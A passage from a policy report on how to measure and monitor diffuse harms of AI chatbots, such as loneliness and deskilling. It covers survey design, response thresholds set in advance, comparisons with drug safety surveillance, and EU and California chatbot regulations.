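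Two chatbots with the same index may need different fixes, one because it makes people lonelier and the other because its users learn less. Reporting each harm on its own line is therefore the better default. A publisher who also wants an index could report the range of ranks each chatbot receives under all the weights that reasonable people might choose. A chatbot that always ranks first or second is a safer choice than one that ranks first under some weights and ninth under others.

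### How accurate figures can mislead

Multiplying a small survey effect by 100 million users can produce a precise-looking number, such as 2,680,000 additional lonely people. Because the underlying experiment had a wide interval, it would be more honest to report "probably a few million, possibly far fewer."

Averages can hide harm to the people who are worst affected. Suppose 5 million of the chatbot's users are children, and their yearly risk of depression rises by 1 percentage point, while the risk for the 95 million adults falls by 0.05 points. That means 50,000 more cases among children and 47,500 fewer among adults. The average risk rises by only 0.0025 points, which no realistic survey could distinguish from zero. An average can hide harm to heavy users in the same way, so the evaluator should publish separate results for children and heavy users even when the overall effect is tiny.

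A company can also improve a score without helping anyone. If it reports how many break reminders it shows, it can double the figure by showing them twice as often, even if users dismiss every one. The report should pair the count with an outcome, such as whether people randomly assigned more reminders sleep longer than those assigned fewer.

Another weakness of total burden is that it can rise merely because a product becomes more popular. The next table uses invented numbers for a chatbot that causes six-month episodes of mild depression.

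| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million | 500 million |
| Added risk per user | 0.10 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Total healthy years lost | 3,625 | 18,125 |
| Healthy time lost per user | 38 minutes | 19 minutes |

The product became half as harmful to each user, but the total loss grew fivefold. A designer checking whether the latest changes worked needs the per-user figure, while a health service planning for more patients needs the total.

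The per-user average can also mislead. If 10 million people each lose 38 minutes, and the company then attracts 90 million occasional users who lose nothing, the average falls to about 4 minutes although nobody is better off. Reporting heavy and occasional users separately prevents this.

In the Bay Area forecast, each of roughly 7 million residents would, on average, lose about an hour of healthy life a year from less walking and cycling and gain about 16 hours from fewer crashes.

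### Monitoring after release

A report needs new data, because a developer may change its chatbot many times in a year. The simplest source is a *survey panel*, a group of people who answer the same questions every few months. The panel should include children, with their parents' consent, and people who stop using the chatbot. If unhappy users leave and the survey drops them, the remaining users will seem to get happier.

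To avoid self-selection, a developer can give a new feature to a random group of users and survey both them and users who did not receive it. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD in loneliness would take about 6,300 people in each group. Paying participants $20 per survey for four surveys would cost about $1 million a year.

Evaluators could monitor deskilling by giving trainees a yearly supervised test without AI. The questions should change each year so that teachers and developers cannot prepare trainees for particular ones.

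Independent researchers also need usage data, but they could do many studies without reading conversations, using only hours of use, time of day, model version and active features. In the deactivation experiment, 326 of the 625 participants shared their ChatGPT records, so voluntary sharing can work, although people who agree to share may differ from those who refuse.

The company should decide how it will respond before it sees any results. Otherwise it can always find a reason why a bad result falls just short of requiring action. The thresholds below are invented examples for a feature that might increase loneliness.

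| Harms compatible with the data (95% interval) | Response |
|---|---|
| None above 0.05 SD | Measure again in a year |
| Some above 0.05 SD, but zero is also possible | Survey more people |
| Only harmful values, some above 0.05 SD | Investigate, and repeat the study with new participants within three months |
| The repeat study gives the same result | Switch the feature off by default, or publish the reasons for keeping it |

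Surveying more people when the result is unclear keeps a company from avoiding alarms by running tiny studies. The repeat study guards against false alarms. A company that checks 20 harmless features every quarter makes 80 comparisons a year, and about two will look harmful by chance. If a second study must agree before the company changes a product, it can expect about one needless change every 20 years.

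A company that waits for two studies to detect a harm before acting will miss more real harms. With 6,300 people in each group, one study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.05 SD, but the chance that two studies both detect it is only 64%. A company might reasonably switch off a feature aimed at children after the first study detects harm, then restore it if the second finds none.

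### What drug safety surveillance can and cannot detect

A trial with a few thousand patients will often miss a side effect that affects one in 10,000, so drug regulators have for decades collected reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers once a drug is on sale. Regulators can look for a side effect that appears unusually often in these reports, even without knowing how many people took the drug.

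Suppose 4% of reports about a new drug (40 of 1,000) mention liver failure, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs. The *proportional reporting ratio* is 4 ÷ 1 = 4. Under one widely used rule, reviewers investigate further when there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and a statistical test suggests that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Like the thresholds for loneliness, these criteria are set before the data arrive. Meeting them does not prove that the drug caused the liver failure.

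The method works best for events that are rare and happen soon after exposure. In 1999, American health officials suspended their recommendation of a new rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants. Further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that year. A similar system for chatbots could probably have picked out several cases of bromide poisoning, since doctors rarely see it.

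A system that relies on people to report harms would be much worse at detecting a small rise in a common problem than in a rare one. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) was on the market for five years before its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. The decisive evidence was a randomized trial in which it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are so common that a doctor whose patient had one would seldom have suspected the painkiller. Loneliness and depression are even more common, and few people would think to report either as a side effect of a chatbot.

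Drug regulators partly solve this problem by comparing the medical records of people who took a drug with those of people who did not. This works because pharmacies record who received which drug, at what dose and when. No comparable record exists for AI. The developer has the usage logs, a clinic has the diagnosis, and the same person may use several chatbots, each of which changes during the year. American regulators can also require a drug company to run new studies after approval. For diffuse harms, that power would be more useful to copy than the reporting system.

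### What current rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for AI developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the code's rules for the most advanced models. Companies that sign must monitor their models after release and gather information about "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Because of the "and/or", a company could study what its model can do without measuring what it does to people. The chapter lists user surveys and support for academic research only as examples of suitable methods.

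The Code does require companies to set thresholds in advance. For each systemic risk, a company must normally define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may use other criteria for some risks if tiers are unsuitable, so a company that identified dependence as a systemic risk could adopt thresholds like the ones above. But companies identify which risks are systemic, apart from a list that every signatory must assess.

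Signatories also have to report serious incidents. They must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15 days. They must report even if they have only a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm. These reports record actual outcomes, but each one needs dates, a victim or affected group, and a chain of events, so a slight increase in loneliness among millions of people would be hard to report this way.

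California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. According to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention starting in July 2027. The reports may contain only the number of times the operator referred users to crisis services in the previous year and its procedures for handling suicidal thoughts, and both are required.

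The number of referrals, like most incident counts, has no denominator, and it doesn't show whether anyone called the crisis line. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have required regular independent audits and data on how often suicidal thoughts came up. Varma doubts that telling users a chatbot is not human will counteract its emotional realism, and the annual reports will not show whether it does.

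A second California law, SB 1119, goes further for children. The governor signed it in September 2026 with OpenAI's support, and lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). From July 2027, before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and summarize "any evaluation" of each harm the law covers (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests.

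Psychological harm counts only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable, which leaves out most mild loneliness. Lost skill is not on the list. The law also requires independent audits, the first by January 2029 for chatbots already on the market, but these mainly check whether the operator followed the rules. The public gets a high-level summary, while any full report the state's attorney general obtains remains confidential. Operators with yearly revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032.

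Lawmakers had considered stronger requirements. The June version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), would have required operators to assess the likelihood of each harm, differences between age groups and "empirical data from actual use". It would also have allowed qualified researchers to obtain anonymized audit data. The final law includes none of this, and the successive versions that CalMatters (2026) collected show that lawmakers also removed a yearly public report by the attorney general. The loss of researcher access may matter less than it seems, because audit data about a company's procedures would not have shown whether children became lonelier. Dropping the requirement to assess data from actual use was probably the greater loss.

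| Rule | What companies must report | Data on what happens to users |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Risk assessments and serious incidents | Yes for serious incidents, optional for diffuse harms |
| SB 243 | Crisis referrals and procedures | No |
| SB 1119 | Summaries of safety policies and audits | Not explicitly |

Other American states have also passed chatbot laws. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws before California passed SB 1119. It tracks whether laws require risk assessments, audits, testing and reports, among other things, but has no category for measuring changes in users' health or skills. Oregon's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires annual filings, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's SB 813, which Senator McNerney's office calls the first law of its kind in the country, creates a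 voluntary system of independent AI assessments. An assessor could include diffuse harms, but no company has to take part.

Anthropic's repeated survey of Claude users is much closer to outcome monitoring than OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance. But both efforts are voluntary, and publishing one study does not commit a company to publishing the next, especially if the results are worse.

### Privacy, cost and access to data

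Companies have good reasons to be careful with usage data. People tell chatbots about affairs, debts and suicidal thoughts, and linking those conversations to medical records would create a dangerous file even with the names removed. California's new law also prohibits operators from using or sharing a child's personal information except to provide the service, protect users or comply with the law. A company could reasonably worry that giving such information to a university would break that rule, so protecting children's privacy could make it harder to find out whether chatbots harm them.

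Cost is a weaker objection for large companies. The $1 million survey panel would cost a company that earns $500 million a year 0.2% of its revenue, but it could ruin a startup. In April 2026, a business coalition called an early version of SB 1119 "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless amended, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). By July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported, the coalition was objecting to overly prescriptive and burdensome requirements, and another group warned of disproportionate costs for startups. Exempting small companies would meet much of the objection about cost, though a small company can still have millions of users.

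Companies have a reason not to measure a harm when it is unclear whether their product caused it. A company that publishes the number of depressed users may face headlines and lawsuits blaming its chatbot, even if those users were depressed before they started using it. A competitor that never asked its users will look safer. Regulators can reduce this disadvantage by requiring every large company to ask the same questions and include a comparator. Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a similar rule could cover survey results.

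Researchers reply that they need access because the causes are uncertain. The developer holds the usage data, and if it also decides which studies to run and publish, outsiders cannot tell whether a reassuring result is typical. SmarterArticles' blog post *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that a World Health Organization workshop recommended tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. It also reports that researchers who met in North Carolina in October agreed to build shared research infrastructure.

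Companies could provide much of this access without handing over conversations. Researchers could send their analysis to the company's servers and receive only totals for large groups, with an independent auditor checking that the company ran it correctly. For studies that need individual records, researchers could ask permission from participants, and from parents if the participants are children.

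From July 2027, children's sessions with a companion chatbot in California will end after one hour, with a limit of two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. This will give researchers a good opportunity to compare changes in loneliness and sleep among Californian teenagers with changes among teenagers in states without such limits. They would have to begin surveying both groups before July 2027, and the law does not require anyone to do so.
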